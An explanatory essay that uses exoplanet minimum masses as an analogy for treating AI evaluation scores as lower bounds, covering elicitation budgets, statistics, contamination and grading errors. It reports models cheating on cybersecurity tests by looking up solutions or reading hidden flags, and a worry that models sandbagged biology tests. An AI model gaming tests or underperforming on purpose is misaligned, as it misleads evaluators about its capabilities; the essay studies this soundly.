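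Kiefer inferred the inclination from an error estimate in Gaia's first data release, published in 2016. The release contained no orbits, but it included a measure of how badly each star's measured positions fitted the steady motion of a single star. The typical misfit was 0.5 milliarcseconds, and for HD 114762 it was 1.09. An edge-on orbit would have moved the star by only 0.12 milliarcseconds. A misfit about nine times as large requires sin *i* to be about 1/9, which means an inclination of roughly 6 degrees.

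Kiefer did this more carefully by simulating Gaia's measurements for many inclinations. He first found an inclination of 4.9 degrees and a mass 141 times Jupiter's. A second, much more distant companion could have caused part of the misfit, so he made a generous allowance for it and got 6.2 degrees and 108 Jupiter masses, with an uncertainty of about 30. Both masses are too large for a planet.

Winn later combined the Doppler velocities with an orbit from Gaia's third data release. He found an inclination of 3.63 ± 0.06 degrees and a mass of 0.215 Suns, or about 225 Jupiters, which makes the supposed planet a small star. Kiefer was right that it is not a planet, but his final estimate was less than half the true mass, and his allowance for the distant companion had moved the estimate in the wrong direction.

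At this tilt, almost all of the star's motion was hidden. The semi-amplitude is 612 metres per second, but it would be about 9.7 kilometres per second if we saw the orbit edge-on. A randomly oriented orbit has about a 1 in 500 chance (1 − cos 3.63°) of being within 3.63 degrees of face-on. Radial velocity had yielded 1,186 confirmed planets by June 2026, according to Wallace and colleagues, and among that many randomly oriented orbits we would expect about two to be this close to face-on. For HD 114762, the probability was also higher than 1 in 500 once its minimum mass was known, because few brown dwarfs orbit close to Sun-like stars.

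Dividing the minimum mass by sin *i* does not give the right answer here. The sine of 3.63 degrees is 0.0633, and 11 divided by 0.0633 is only 174 Jupiter masses. Most of the shortfall comes from two other masses in the calculation:

| Calculation | Companion's mass |
|---|---|
| 11 Jupiter masses divided by sin *i* | 174 Jupiter masses |
| Full formula, with a star of 0.80 solar masses | 194 Jupiter masses |
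| Full formula, with a star of 1.01 solar masses | 225 Jupiter masses |

The usual shortcut ignores the companion's own mass, which here is almost a quarter of the star's. Including it, with the orbit and the stellar mass of 0.80 solar masses that Kiefer lists, gives a companion of 194 Jupiter masses. Getting Winn's figure from the same velocities and tilt requires a star of about 1.01 solar masses. So even a precise inclination leaves some uncertainty in the companion's mass, because astronomers still have to estimate the star's mass.

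### When the two methods agree, and when they don't

HD 114762 is a rare extreme. The star BD-17 0063 has a companion with a minimum mass of 5.1 Jupiter masses and a period of 656 days. Winn found that its orbit is inclined by 81 ± 4 degrees, so its true mass is 5.16 Jupiter masses, about 1% above the minimum.

Winn also tested whether the two methods agree before he combined them. Astrometry gives both the size of the star's orbit and its tilt, and from these one can predict the semi-amplitude:

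*K* = (2π / *P*) × *r* sin *i* / √(1 − *e*²)

Here *r* is half the long axis of the star's orbit. For BD-17 0063, the Gaia orbit predicts 147 (+45/−24) metres per second, which is consistent with the Doppler measurement of 172.5. The Doppler measurement is far more precise, and Gaia mainly contributes the tilt.

Besides HD 114762, Winn compared seven stars in this way, and only three passed. One of the other four probably has additional planets that the Gaia orbit did not include. For two more, Gaia's stated uncertainties may have been unreliable. Winn found no explanation for the fourth, HIP 66074. Gaia data first pointed to this planet, and only ten precise velocities were available to check it. Winn lists a mass of 0.445 Jupiter masses and a nearly edge-on orbit, but these values are hard to trust because they come from a combined fit to conflicting measurements.

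A second method can therefore be wrong too, and seven stars are too few to show how often. In June 2026, ESA published individual position measurements for 12 objects to help astronomers prepare for the full release, as its *Gaia DR4 pre-release* (2026) describes. Hobbs fitted an orbit to the measurements of HD 114762, but he had to use a statistical model that gives less weight to outlying measurements before the period and eccentricity matched the Doppler values.

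### Gaia's fourth data release

ESA published Gaia's fourth data release on 2 December 2026. It covers 66 months of observations, about half of Gaia's total, according to CNRS's *Gaia DR4* (2026). Max Planck Institute for Astronomy's *A Bonanza for Astronomy* (2026) notes that it is the first release to include all the individual measurements, for about 2.8 billion objects. Before this release, Winn and others had to work with summaries of orbits that the Gaia team had already fitted. They can now fit Gaia's positions together with their own velocity measurements, and add a second planet to the model where one is needed.

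The release also contains ready-made orbits. Cowing (2026), in *Gaia Data Release 4*, reproduces the summary of a paper by Johannes Sahlmann and colleagues, who ran the search for planets. Their software produced 150,830 orbits, most of them for companions much heavier than planets. About 1,500 of the orbits, or 1%, are compatible with a planet. These include orbits for many stars already known to have giant planets, as well as new discoveries. The third release, based on 34 months of data, had 73 astrometric detections in its list of possible planets. The papers planned for the new release, listed in ESA's *Gaia DR4 papers*, include a catalogue of planet candidates and a paper on finding orbits with the help of radial velocities.

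Forecasts of how many planets the data would reveal are much higher. Lammers and Winn (2025), in *On the Exoplanet Yield of Gaia Astrometry*, predicted about 7,500 giant planets from the fourth release and 120,000 from the fifth, which will cover ten and a half years. A 2014 forecast was 21,000 for the fourth release, but Hobbs notes that it counted planets whose periods would be poorly known. The 1,500 or so orbits come from one team's processing, and other astronomers have only just begun to search the individual measurements, so the smaller number does not show that the forecasts were wrong. Gough (2026), in *Gaia's Newest Data Release Cements Its Status As A "Discovery Machine"*, already refers to "thousands of new candidate exoplanets".

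Some of the candidates will turn out not to be planets. Gaia measures the centre of the combined light from a star and any companion too close to separate from it. That centre stays still when two stars of the same mass and brightness orbit each other, but if they differ slightly, it moves a little, as a single star with a planet would. Radial velocities can often reveal such a pair, because each star moves at kilometres per second, so each method can be used to check the other.

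Among planets first found by radial velocity, the new data will help most with giants whose periods are between about one and five years. Small planets, and those very close to their stars, move their stars too little for Gaia to detect. Astronomers will still know only the minimum masses of these planets unless the planets transit, have detectable light of their own or belong to a compact system.

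## In what sense is an evaluation score a lower bound?

A planet can't be lighter than its minimum mass. The usual reason for treating a test score as a lower bound on a model's ability is that a model that has done a task can evidently do it, while a model that failed might have succeeded with better elicitation.

### Success and failure

In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) apply this argument to tests for dangerous abilities. They argue that if an AI system finds a certain class of security flaw during a test, the result "conclusively establishes" that it can find such flaws. Failure is much weaker evidence of inability, because nobody has a principled way to tell whether an evaluator has elicited a system's best performance. They cite a new scaffold that raised GPT-4 Turbo's success rate at exploiting one kind of software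 flaw from 5% to 71%.

They also give the less obvious reason that language models can pick up a skill from material in the prompt, without retraining. Suppose a model has four of the five skills an attack requires. An evaluator who tests the skills separately will record a failure on the fifth, but the model might learn it from a manual it reads during the attack.

Developers give a similar warning about their own results. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which reports on the model's safety testing, states that "evaluations represent a lower bound on potential capabilities". OpenAI tried various prompts and scaffolds, but warns that longer runs or further training could bring out more capability.

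If scores are lower bounds, a newer model can score lower than an older one without being less capable. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, notes that results on some of OpenAI's biological tests fell slightly with the GPT-6.2 models. He worries that the models may have recognised the tests or underperformed on purpose.

The GPT-6 Astra card also gives what OpenAI calls a conservative upper bound for a test of 60 multiple-choice questions on practical knowledge needed to make a biological weapon. GPT-6 Astra scored 63%, below the experts' 80%, but it had declined to answer many of the questions fully. When OpenAI counted all of those as correct, the score rose to 90%. This is an upper bound only on what it would have scored with the same prompts and tools if it had never refused. The model still got about six questions wrong, and better elicitation might have corrected some of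 those answers.

### An exact version

Suppose an evaluator has chosen a set of tasks. Let *e* stand for an elicitation procedure, including the prompt, the tools, the scaffold, the number of attempts and any further training. *S*(*e*) is the model's expected score under that procedure, meaning the average it would get if the evaluator repeated the whole test many times. *C*(*B*) is the highest expected score among all procedures that cost no more than a budget *B*:

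*C*(*B*) = max { *S*(*e*) : cost(*e*) ≤ *B* }

Any procedure within budget *B* is a candidate for this maximum, so *S*(*e*) ≤ *C*(*B*). A larger budget allows every procedure that a smaller one does, so *C*(*B*) cannot fall as *B* grows. Both statements follow from the definition. The elicitation gap is *C*(*B*) − *S*(*e*).

A real test gives only an estimate of *S*(*e*), because the model may have been lucky. If it solves 40 of 100 tasks and we treat the tasks as independent, we can be 95% confident that its expected score is at least about 32%.

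Here is an invented example with three procedures:

| Procedure | Cost | *S*(*e*) | Affordable with $1,000? | Affordable with $10,000? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | $100 | 40% | Yes | Yes |
| Five copies of the model criticising one another | $800 | 35% | Yes | Yes |
| Scaffold with a command line and web search | $6,000 | 70% | No | Yes |

If these are the only procedures, *C*($1,000) is 40% and *C*($10,000) is 70%. The five copies cost eight times as much as the plain prompt and do worse, so *S* can fall as spending rises. *C* can't fall as the budget rises, because an evaluator with $1,000 can still run the plain prompt and keep the rest of the money.

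If an evaluator runs only the plain prompt, the elicitation gap is zero at a budget of $1,000 and 30 points at $10,000. The scaffold's score of 70% is a lower bound on *C*($10,000), but it is far above *C*($1,000). A score is therefore a guaranteed lower bound only for budgets large enough to cover the cost of the procedure that produced it.

Nobody has the full list of procedures for a real model. If some untried prompt costing $50 would score 60%, then *C*($1,000) is 60%, even if the best score anyone has obtained for less than $1,000 is 40%.

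Real budgets include more than money. A developer can retrain its own model, whereas an outside attacker may have more time but no access to the weights. Neither budget covers everything in the other, so either *C* could be higher, and the developer's score may not be a lower bound on what the attacker could achieve. Barnett and Thiergart add that for misuse, evaluators need to consider only what people could draw out of a model. A model acting on its own might use abilities that no evaluator had found, and then no human's budget would limit what it could do.

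### One mass, many capabilities

51 Pegasi b has one mass, however much effort astronomers put into measuring it, but a model has a different *C* for each budget and each set of tasks. In the example above, 40% and 70% are both correct answers to the question of what the model can do, because the question doesn't specify a budget.

We can't avoid this by imagining an unlimited budget, because with enough money we could train the model so much further that it became, in effect, a different model. The boundary between bringing out an ability and adding a new one is vague. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) draws a sharper boundary. It calls a capability latent if someone can bring it out by prompting or by "steering", which means altering the model's internal activity as it runs, and absent if the model would need training to acquire it. But this puts a skill that takes an hour of training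 in the same class as one that takes a year, whereas a stated budget lets us distinguish them by cost.

A model's score depends as much on its tools as on its training. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (Riegler, Schwall et al., 2026) argues that the ability to carry out cyberattacks belongs to the model, the scaffold and the evaluation protocol together. It cites results in which the same model passed between 20% and 80% of 89 tasks, depending on the scaffold.

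A theory can give each AI system a single true value, like a planet's mass. In *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024) place every system at some level of danger on one scale. They rank tests by the level each can detect and take the highest level detected as their estimate. They assume that no test detects a level above the true one, so the estimate can't be too high. It will be too low if the tests near the true level miss what they are meant to detect.

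Their formula gives the likely size of the error. If the tests detect danger at a constant rate *r* per level, the chance that the estimate is more than *d* levels too low is e^(−*rd*), and the average shortfall is about 1/*r*. With a rate of 0.5 per level, the estimate would be two levels too low on average. The formula is simple because it assumes that all dangers lie on one scale and that no test gives a false alarm. Bova and colleagues also concede that the detection rate will usually be hard to measure accurately.

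### Percentages don't multiply like masses

An orbit inclined by 30 degrees makes a planet's true mass twice the minimum, whether that minimum is one Earth or five Jupiters. Percentage scores have no equivalent factor. In the invented example, better elicitation raised a score from 40% to 70%. We could describe this as a gain of 30 points, as multiplying the score by 1.75, or as multiplying the odds of success by 3.5. (The odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure.) These descriptions agree for a score of 40% but not for others:

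| Original score | Add 30 points | Multiply score by 1.75 | Multiply odds by 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 35% | 9% | 16% |
| 40% | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| 80% | 110% | 140% | 93% |

Only the odds give a possible result in every row. People usually work with the logarithm of the odds, called the log-odds, because multiplying the odds by 3.5 then becomes adding 1.25. In 1960 the Danish statistician Georg Rasch proposed a theory of exam results in which the log-odds of a correct answer equal the person's ability minus the question's difficulty. If this theory held for AI models, a given improvement in ability would add the same amount to the log-odds on every task.

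It would not add that amount to the log-odds of the overall score, though. Suppose half the tasks are easy, with an 88% chance of success, and half are hard, with a 12% chance. The overall score is 50%. Multiplying the odds on each task by 3.5 raises the chances to about 96% and 32%, so the overall score becomes 64%. Multiplying the odds of the overall score by 3.5 would give 78%. The log-odds also have no finite value at 0% or 100%, so a model that fails every task can't be placed on the scale.

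The length of task that a model can complete is closer to a mass, since it starts at zero and has no ceiling. Evaluators measure how long tasks take people, give the same tasks to a model, and estimate the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. For the GPT-6 Astra card, the AI Security Institute measured this on competition mathematics problems that the model had to answer without first writing out its reasoning. The result was 30.9 minutes, compared with 3.6 minutes for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. It makes sense to say that the newer model's task length is 8.6 times as long, although the institute warned that this model may have seen some of the problems in training.

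If the odds of success halve whenever the length of a task doubles, then multiplying the odds by 3.5 also multiplies the task length a model can handle at a given success rate by 3.5. If the odds fall to a third with each doubling, the same improvement multiplies that length by only 2.2. So elicitation can multiply task length, as sin *i* multiplies mass, but the factor may differ from one kind of task to another, and there is no equivalent of orbital geometry to determine how often each factor occurs.

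### What does it mean to have a capability?

As defined, *C* would be 100% for any model that can copy text, because a prompt that contains all the answers costs very little and would let the model score 100%. Evaluators wouldn't accept this result, but to exclude it they need to say what having an ability involves beyond giving the right outputs.

In 1965, the linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished between competence, a speaker's knowledge of a language, and performance, what the speaker says. Tired people make grammatical mistakes without having forgotten the grammar. Cognitive scientists have applied the distinction to other abilities, and it suits elicitation well because a better prompt improves a model's performance without changing its weights.

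*Where MLLMs Fail and Why* (2026) measures a similar distinction in models that handle images as well as text. It compares how often a model succeeds at a step unaided with how often it succeeds when given the correct results of the earlier steps. For example, a model might misread the numbers in a chart but add the misread numbers correctly. Given the right numbers, it would get the right total, which would show that it can add, but not that it can answer questions about charts.

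Philosophers have long tried to explain abilities in terms of what would happen if you tried, so that you can swim if trying to swim would result in your swimming. Some have recently adapted this idea to AI models. It is doubtful whether a model tries to do anything, so instead of trying, they ask whether the model's output is best explained by its doing the task. On their account, a model has an ability if, in some set of conditions, it reliably succeeds whenever that is the best explanation.

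We can check whether a model is doing a task or imitating it by changing the question. Suppose a model answers 84 when asked for 14 times 6. If it is multiplying, its answer should change when we replace the 14 with 15, and stay the same when we replace "times" with "multiplied by". A model that is copying 84 from its prompt will still answer 84 after the first change. Such checks rule out imitation, at least where evaluators can find changes that distinguish it from doing the task.

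The same account explains why a refusal is poor evidence of inability. A model that refuses isn't doing the task, so we should leave that question out of the score. On OpenAI's 60-question test, this leaves about 38 correct answers out of 44, or 86%, compared with 63% when refusals count as failures and 90% when they count as successes. The 86% may be too high if the model refused harder questions more often.

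The account has trouble with a model that always refuses. Suppose a developer trained a model to refuse so reliably that nobody could ever get it to write a fraudulent email. It might still be true that the model would succeed if it tried, but most people would say it can't write one. The human version faces a similar objection, since someone in a coma might raise an arm if they tried, but they can't try. *C*(*B*) gives a clearer answer. If no procedure within the budget overcomes the refusals, *C*(*B*) is zero, though a larger budget that covers retraining may restore the ability. This seems more useful for judging who could misuse a model.

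People also disagree about how reliable a model has to be to count as capable. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) sets a minimum probability of success, so that a lucky guess doesn't count as a capability. But a low probability can be enough for someone who can make many attempts. A model with a 1% chance of solving a problem has a 95% chance of solving it at least once in 300 independent attempts. If a computer program can recognise the right answer, enough attempts make finding it almost certain. A single genuine success proves that the model's chance is above zero, but most people mean more than that when they say a model can do something.

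Other definitions require consistency. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) defines a capability as a stable pattern across groups of similar tasks, partly because a single failure may come from an ambiguous question or a grading error. *The Master Key Hypothesis* averages over many prompts and requires the result to survive small changes in wording. By that standard, a model that succeeds with only one oddly worded prompt lacks the capability, whereas *C*(*B*) counts that success in full. An average better predicts what ordinary users will get from a model, but *C*(*B*) is more relevant to attackers, who need only one working prompt and can reuse it.

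### From test tasks to real work

*S*(*e*) and *C*(*B*) both refer to a particular set of tasks. Barnett and Thiergart point out that if a model answers 60% of a set of cybersecurity questions correctly, we can expect a similar score on other questions from the same set. Real work doesn't come from that set, so we can only draw conclusions about it by assuming that the test tasks are a good substitute, and the definition of *C* doesn't support that assumption.

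A score can overestimate or underestimate how well a model will do at real work. The model will do worse than its score suggests if the work involves unclear goals and interruptions that the test left out, and it may do better if the work allows approaches that the test ruled out.

GPT-6 Astra's results on two tests of troubleshooting in biology labs show how much the choice of tasks matters. One test has 322 questions about virology experiments that have gone wrong, and the model must pick out every true statement from a list. Astra scored 56%, well above the 22% average of 36 expert virologists. In the other test, the model has to explain in its own words how to correct a faulty laboratory procedure. Astra scored 41%, or 45% with refusals counted as correct, which is below the 54% that OpenAI gives as the 80th percentile of experts.

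Neither test involves hands-on laboratory work. OpenAI uses them because it hypothesizes that a lack of practical laboratory skill is one of the main things preventing novices from making known biological weapons. As a precaution, it treats Astra as able to give such novices meaningful help, but it says that studies of people working in real laboratories may change that conclusion.

The Frontier Model Forum describes a more direct test, in which novices work through a simulation of the main steps of an attack, some with the model's help and some without. Evaluators compare how often the two groups succeed. They don't have to assume that one particular skill is the obstacle, but the simulated steps must still be about as hard as the real ones, and the novices about as skilled and persistent as the people they represent.

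## When does a score fail to be a lower bound?

A planet's minimum mass and a model's test score can both be too high to be lower bounds. Astronomers once published a minimum mass of 1.13 Earths for a planet that almost certainly doesn't exist. A model can pass a test by cheating or by recalling the answers, although Barnett and Thiergart treat a completed task as proof of a capability. Luck can also make a percentage score too high.

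### Passing without the ability

A model can pass a test by recalling answers that were in its training data. Evaluators call this contamination. To avoid it, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *TheoPhysEval*, collected 50 unpublished research problems in theoretical physics. Many of the contributing experts changed a problem they had solved in a recent paper so that the published answer no longer applied.

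One of these problems concerns a type of black hole, which has five dimensions in the published version and four in the new one. Two of the weaker models, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3, used the five-dimensional formulas without adapting them and got the answer wrong. They might have passed the published version by copying the same formulas.

Even so, Chandra and colleagues could not rule out leaks, because some of the experts had used AI tools to solve their own problems. They also found that most models did about as well without web access as with it, which suggests that the models had memorised much of the physics literature. That isn't necessarily a flaw in the test, because knowing the standard formulas by heart makes someone a better physicist. Having seen the answers doesn't, though, and it's hard to tell from a score how much of it comes from each kind of memory.

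Cheating is easier to measure, because evaluators can read the record of what a model did. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 leading models 23 cybersecurity tasks under three prompts and audited all 1,518 runs. In these tasks, a model proves it has broken into a system by retrieving a hidden piece of text called a flag. Some models searched the internet for published solutions, and some read the flag from the evaluation's files.

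With the ordinary prompt, the models passed 41.5% of the time on average, but only 26.1% of the time without cheating. Cheating raised some models' scores up to fivefold. The strictest prompt listed forbidden behaviour and warned that cheating meant automatic failure. It cut the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%, but eight models still passed some tasks by cheating, and four models cheated more than before.

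The 26.1% may be too low, since a model that looked up a solution might have been able to find it unaided. It is therefore a reasonable lower bound, unlike the 41.5%. An earlier audit found cheating in only 3.4% of successful runs, compared with 37.1% here, so evaluators can't just subtract a typical amount.

### Wrong marks

Grading errors can raise or lower a score. GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of the 50 physics problems, but Chandra and colleagues at first thought it had failed several more. When the experts looked again, they found subtle mistakes in their own solutions, and in each case the corrected solution agreed with Astra's. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) similarly reports that experts who re-graded leading physics tests found broken evaluations and models already close to the maximum score.

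Errors in a model's favour are harder to notice, because evaluators are more likely to investigate a surprising failure than a pass. If an expert and a model make the same mistake, the model gets a mark for a wrong answer. In the multiplication test with the rounded answer key, a model that used the same rounded arithmetic would have passed the hardest problem. Rechecking only the failures can only raise a score, so evaluators who want a lower bound should recheck some of the passes too.

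Chandra and colleagues removed one source of error by asking for numbers that would be hard to guess. If they had asked for formulas, they might have needed a second AI model to decide whether two differently written formulas were equivalent, and that model could have been wrong.

### Lucky runs

Suppose a model succeeds in eight of ten independent attempts. Its score is 80%, but a less reliable model could have been lucky. If the true chance of success is *p*, the chance of at least eight successes in ten is

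45*p*⁸(1 − *p*)² + 10*p*⁹(1 − *p*) + *p*¹⁰

This probability is 5.5% when *p* is 50% and falls to 5% when *p* is about 49%, so the 95% lower confidence bound is about 49%. If evaluators calculate their bounds this way, at most 5% of the bounds will be above the true value.

| Successes | Score | 95% lower confidence bound |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 10 | 30% | 9% |
| 8 of 10 | 80% | 49% |
| 80 of 100 | 80% | 72% |
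| 12 of 12 | 100% | 78% |
| 49 of 50 | 98% | 91% |

In *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, Bukkapatnam and Karuturi derive exact tests of this kind for the opposite claim, that a model's success rate is below some limit.

These bounds assume that the attempts are independent, which they often aren't. GLM 5.3 solved 21 of the physics problems with web access and 26 without it. Web access probably didn't make the model less able. Most of the difference came from a set of linked problems, in which GLM made an early sign error and carried it into later answers. We learn less from several results with a common cause than from the same number of independent results, so the true uncertainty is larger than it appears from the table.

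### Choosing the best of many prompts

Evaluators who try hard to elicit a model's best performance can introduce another upward error. Suppose they try 20 prompts on the same 50 tasks, and the model's true success rate is 50% with every prompt. The measured scores will still differ by chance, with a standard deviation of

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 50) ≈ 7.1 percentage points

The highest of 20 independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean. The top-scoring prompt will therefore score about 63%, which is 13 points too high, even though it is no better than the others.

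This is consistent with the definition of *C*(*B*) as the best expected score within a budget. A prompt's measured score can exceed *C*(*B*) even though its expected score can't, and picking the highest measured score favours prompts that scored above their expected score by chance.

An ordinary confidence bound doesn't solve the problem. The 95% lower bound is above the true rate of 50% whenever a prompt solves at least 32 of the 50 tasks. Any one prompt has a 3% chance of solving that many, but the chance that at least one of the 20 will is 48%. The best prompt's bound would therefore be too high almost half the time, instead of the intended 5% at most.

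The evaluators can fix this by choosing the best prompt on one set of tasks and running it once on a separate, held-out set. In this example it would score 50% on average, and the ordinary confidence bound would be valid again. If there are no spare tasks, they can get a stricter bound from the Bonferroni correction, which Bukkapatnam and Karuturi use for testing several capabilities at once. It divides the permitted error rate by the number of tests. With 20 prompts, the best one would have to solve 36 of the 50 tasks before the evaluators could conclude that its true rate was above 50%.

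The inflation is 13 points when all the tasks are equally difficult. If the model had an 88% chance of solving each task in one half of the set and a 12% chance for each task in the other half, luck would affect the score less and the inflation would be about 9 points. With 500 equally difficult tasks, it would be about 4 points.

### The Zero Energy network

Even an honest, correctly graded and repeatable success supports only a claim about conditions like those of the test. The AI Security Institute (AISI) spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network for testing whether models can carry out a cyberattack unaided. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains that, unlike the institute's earlier networks, Zero Energy contains no deliberate weakness for models to find.

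The models had to obtain the scrambled password of the main administrator account in the company's research division. They began with a connection to the network but no login details, and AISI gave them no hints. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

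Chance can't explain these results. Twelve successes in 12 runs give a lower bound of 78% on the success rate, and 11 in 11 give 76%. Leaving out unfinished runs could inflate the rate, but even if we added one failure to GPT-6 Astra's 11 successes, the bound would still be 66%.

But the conditions were easier than those of many real attacks. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, relays AISI's report that security software ran on the machines but no person or AI system was there to respond to an intrusion. The median successful run lasted 15.4 hours for GPT-6.2 Astra and 42.6 hours for GPT-6 Astra, so a security team might have had time to notice the attack and cut it off.

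AISI had also turned off a Windows feature that protects stored login details, because it did not work well on the simulated machines. The network was small, with no real users or cloud services, and its software lacked the latest security updates. AISI had switched off the models' own safeguards, so the results don't show which tasks the public versions would refuse.

A misconfigured router made the task even easier by letting the models disguise their connections as coming from inside the network. They could then reach protected internal systems directly, without first breaking into the outward-facing machines. The runs are therefore strong evidence that both models can take over a hardened, undefended network once they can reach its internal systems. They are weaker evidence that the models could get that far from outside, and they don't show what would happen against an active security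 team.

AISI limited an earlier claim to the conditions it had tested. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview completed an attack on a simpler simulated network in three of ten attempts. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test* quotes AISI's conclusion that the model could attack at least "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" once someone had gained access to the network. The result is a lower bound under those conditions.

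### Alpha Centauri Bb

Astronomers can calculate a minimum mass from any regular change in a star's velocity, whether or not a planet causes it. In 2012, Xavier Dumusque and colleagues reported a planet around Alpha Centauri B, based on 459 velocity measurements taken over four years. The signal had a period of 3.24 days and a semi-amplitude of only 0.51 metres per second, which gave a minimum mass of 1.13 Earths.

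To find such a small signal, they had to account for much larger ones. The star's orbit with its neighbour, Alpha Centauri A, changed its velocity by hundreds of metres per second. Activity on the star's surface added a few metres per second. For example, as a dark starspot crosses the disc, it blocks light first from the side turning towards us and then from the side turning away. This shifts the average positions of the spectral lines slightly to the red and then to the blue, although the star hasn't changed speed.

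Other astronomers soon questioned how the team had modelled this activity. Rajpaul, Aigrain and Roberts (2015), in *Ghost in the time series*, then traced the signal to the times of the observations. A telescope can observe a star only on certain nights and at certain hours, and the resulting gaps can make a slow drift look like a regular oscillation. For Alpha Centauri B, the gaps tended to produce an apparent period of about 3.24 days, as well as some close to the star's rotation period and half of it. When Dumusque and colleagues removed the effects of starspots at the periods related to rotation, they unintentionally made the 3.24-day signal stand out.

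Rajpaul and colleagues tested this explanation by creating artificial velocities for a star with no planet, using the real observation times and realistic stellar activity. The original analysis falsely detected a planet in them, with a period of 3.2358 days and a semi-amplitude of 0.46 metres per second. They repeated the test ten times with different artificial data, and the same period appeared every time.

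Searching many possible periods creates the same problem as searching many prompts. Rajpaul and colleagues generated 100,000 sets of pure noise. Every set contained a signal with a period between 2 and 10 days that looked more significant than the 3.24-day signal in the real velocities before they were corrected for stellar activity.

*Semi-supervised standardized detection of extrasolar planets* (2022) still describes the detection as debated and cites a further statistical analysis from 2021. But the artificial data are strong evidence against the planet, because they show that the original method would have reported a planet whether or not there was one.

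### HD 111232

The published minimum mass of a real planet can also be too high. In 2004, Michel Mayor and colleagues announced a planet around the star HD 111232, with a minimum mass of 6.7 Jupiters. *Low Mass Companions for Five Solar-Type Stars* (2008) reported almost the same signal, with a semi-amplitude of 162 metres per second instead of 159, but gave a minimum mass of 8.1 Jupiters.

Most of the difference comes from the star's mass. The 2008 calculation used 1.06 Suns, while a minimum of 6.7 Jupiters requires a star of about 0.76 Suns. Winn later adopted 0.897 Suns, which would give about 7.5 Jupiters with either set of measurements. If that stellar mass is right and the orbit is close to edge-on, the planet is lighter than its 2008 "minimum". An error in the star's mass affects the calculated minimum at any orbital tilt, as it did for HD 114762.

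Both teams had also assumed that the star had only one companion. Winn found that their combined velocities don't fit a single planet, even though the periods the teams had found, 1,143 and 1,118 days, seemed to confirm each other. With 58 more measurements and an allowance for a slow extra drift, the best period was 917 days, but the fit was still poor. *The Masses of a Sample of Radial-Velocity Exoplanets with Astrometric Measurements* (2023) lists a second companion of about 21 Jupiter masses on a much wider orbit.

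A distant companion changes the star's velocity slowly over a few years, and a one-planet model can mistake part of that change for the planet's signal. The minimum mass is proportional to the cube root of the period, so shortening the period from 1,118 to 917 days would lower it by about 6% if nothing else changed. The semi-amplitude would probably change too, and Winn did not give a corrected minimum mass.

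### What to check before calling a number a minimum

Each of these failures suggests a check that astronomers or evaluators can make:

| Possible problem | Check for a planet | Check for a model |
|---|---|---|
| The signal or success has another cause | Run the same analysis on artificial data with no planet | Read the records of successful runs and use questions whose answers aren't public |
| The reference value is wrong | Compare independent estimates of the star's mass | Have experts check passes as well as failures |
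| The result is luck | Allow for measurement noise and the number of periods searched | Calculate a lower confidence bound, using held-out tasks if there was a choice of prompts |
| The description leaves something out | Fit all the velocities together and look for other companions | State the test's tools, starting access and defences as part of the claim |

Evaluators could also adapt the astronomers' use of artificial data by removing information a model needs to solve a task. If the model still passes, it must have guessed or found the answer some other way.

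Some problems are easy to correct. Astronomers can recalculate a minimum mass with a better estimate of the star's mass, and evaluators can report 49% instead of 80% when they have only ten attempts. Contamination is harder to correct because evaluators rarely know which answers a model has seen, so they usually need new questions.

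## How far does more effort raise the score?

Three decades of further measurements have changed the estimated minimum mass of 51 Pegasi b only from 0.47 to 0.478 Jupiter masses. Extra effort can change a test result far more. AISI's *More compute, more capability* describes a set of hacking tasks on which evaluators raised the models' working budget twentyfold. The best models went from handling tasks that take a skilled person about 2 hours to handling tasks that take about 14, a sevenfold increase. A planet's true mass is at least seven times its minimum mass only if its orbit lies within about 8 degrees of face-on, which happens by chance about 1% of the time.

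More velocity measurements reduce the noise in *K*, so the minimum mass settles near a fixed value instead of climbing towards the true mass. It changes much only if an error is corrected, such as a wrong mass for the star, and the correction can raise or lower it. In a test, however, effort helps determine the score. *C*(*B*), the best expected score within a budget *B*, can rise but never fall as *B* grows.

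### Better prompts

A model can fail because it gives its answer in a form the grader can't read, or because it does only part of the work and leaves the rest to the user. A clearer prompt often fixes these failures with very little effort.

A prompt can also tell the model to write out its reasoning before it answers. Language models read and write text in tokens, short pieces that are often parts of words, and they do a limited amount of computation for each one. Writing out the steps therefore gives a model more computation and lets it use earlier results in later steps. Most leading models now reason this way by default, and evaluators control the amount with a setting called reasoning effort.

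Published tests often omit the reasoning setting. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) audited thousands of academic papers that test language models. Of the full-text articles on models with a reasoning mode, only 21% disclosed whether it was on. Readers of the other 79% can't tell whether a low score came from a model with its reasoning switched off.

Gringras and Salahshoor also calculate how small losses could compound. If nine choices, such as the prompt and the tools, each preserve 95% of a model's performance, all nine together preserve 63%. At 90% each, they preserve 39%. The calculation treats the choices as independent. They call this a simplification, because a good tool can make up for a poor prompt.

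A single prompt is sometimes enough to solve an open problem. In October 2026, OpenAI published results by an unreleased model on 372 open problems in mathematics, out of about 4,000 that it had tried. Of the 372, 63% are full solutions and another 27% solve special cases (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026, *On mass-produced math*). Most of the results came from a single prompt to a single AI agent (Dent, 2026, *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*). The human effort per problem was therefore small, but the computing effort wasn't. Leech and colleagues estimate very roughly that each result took 1 to 20 million tokens, or $100 to $1,000.

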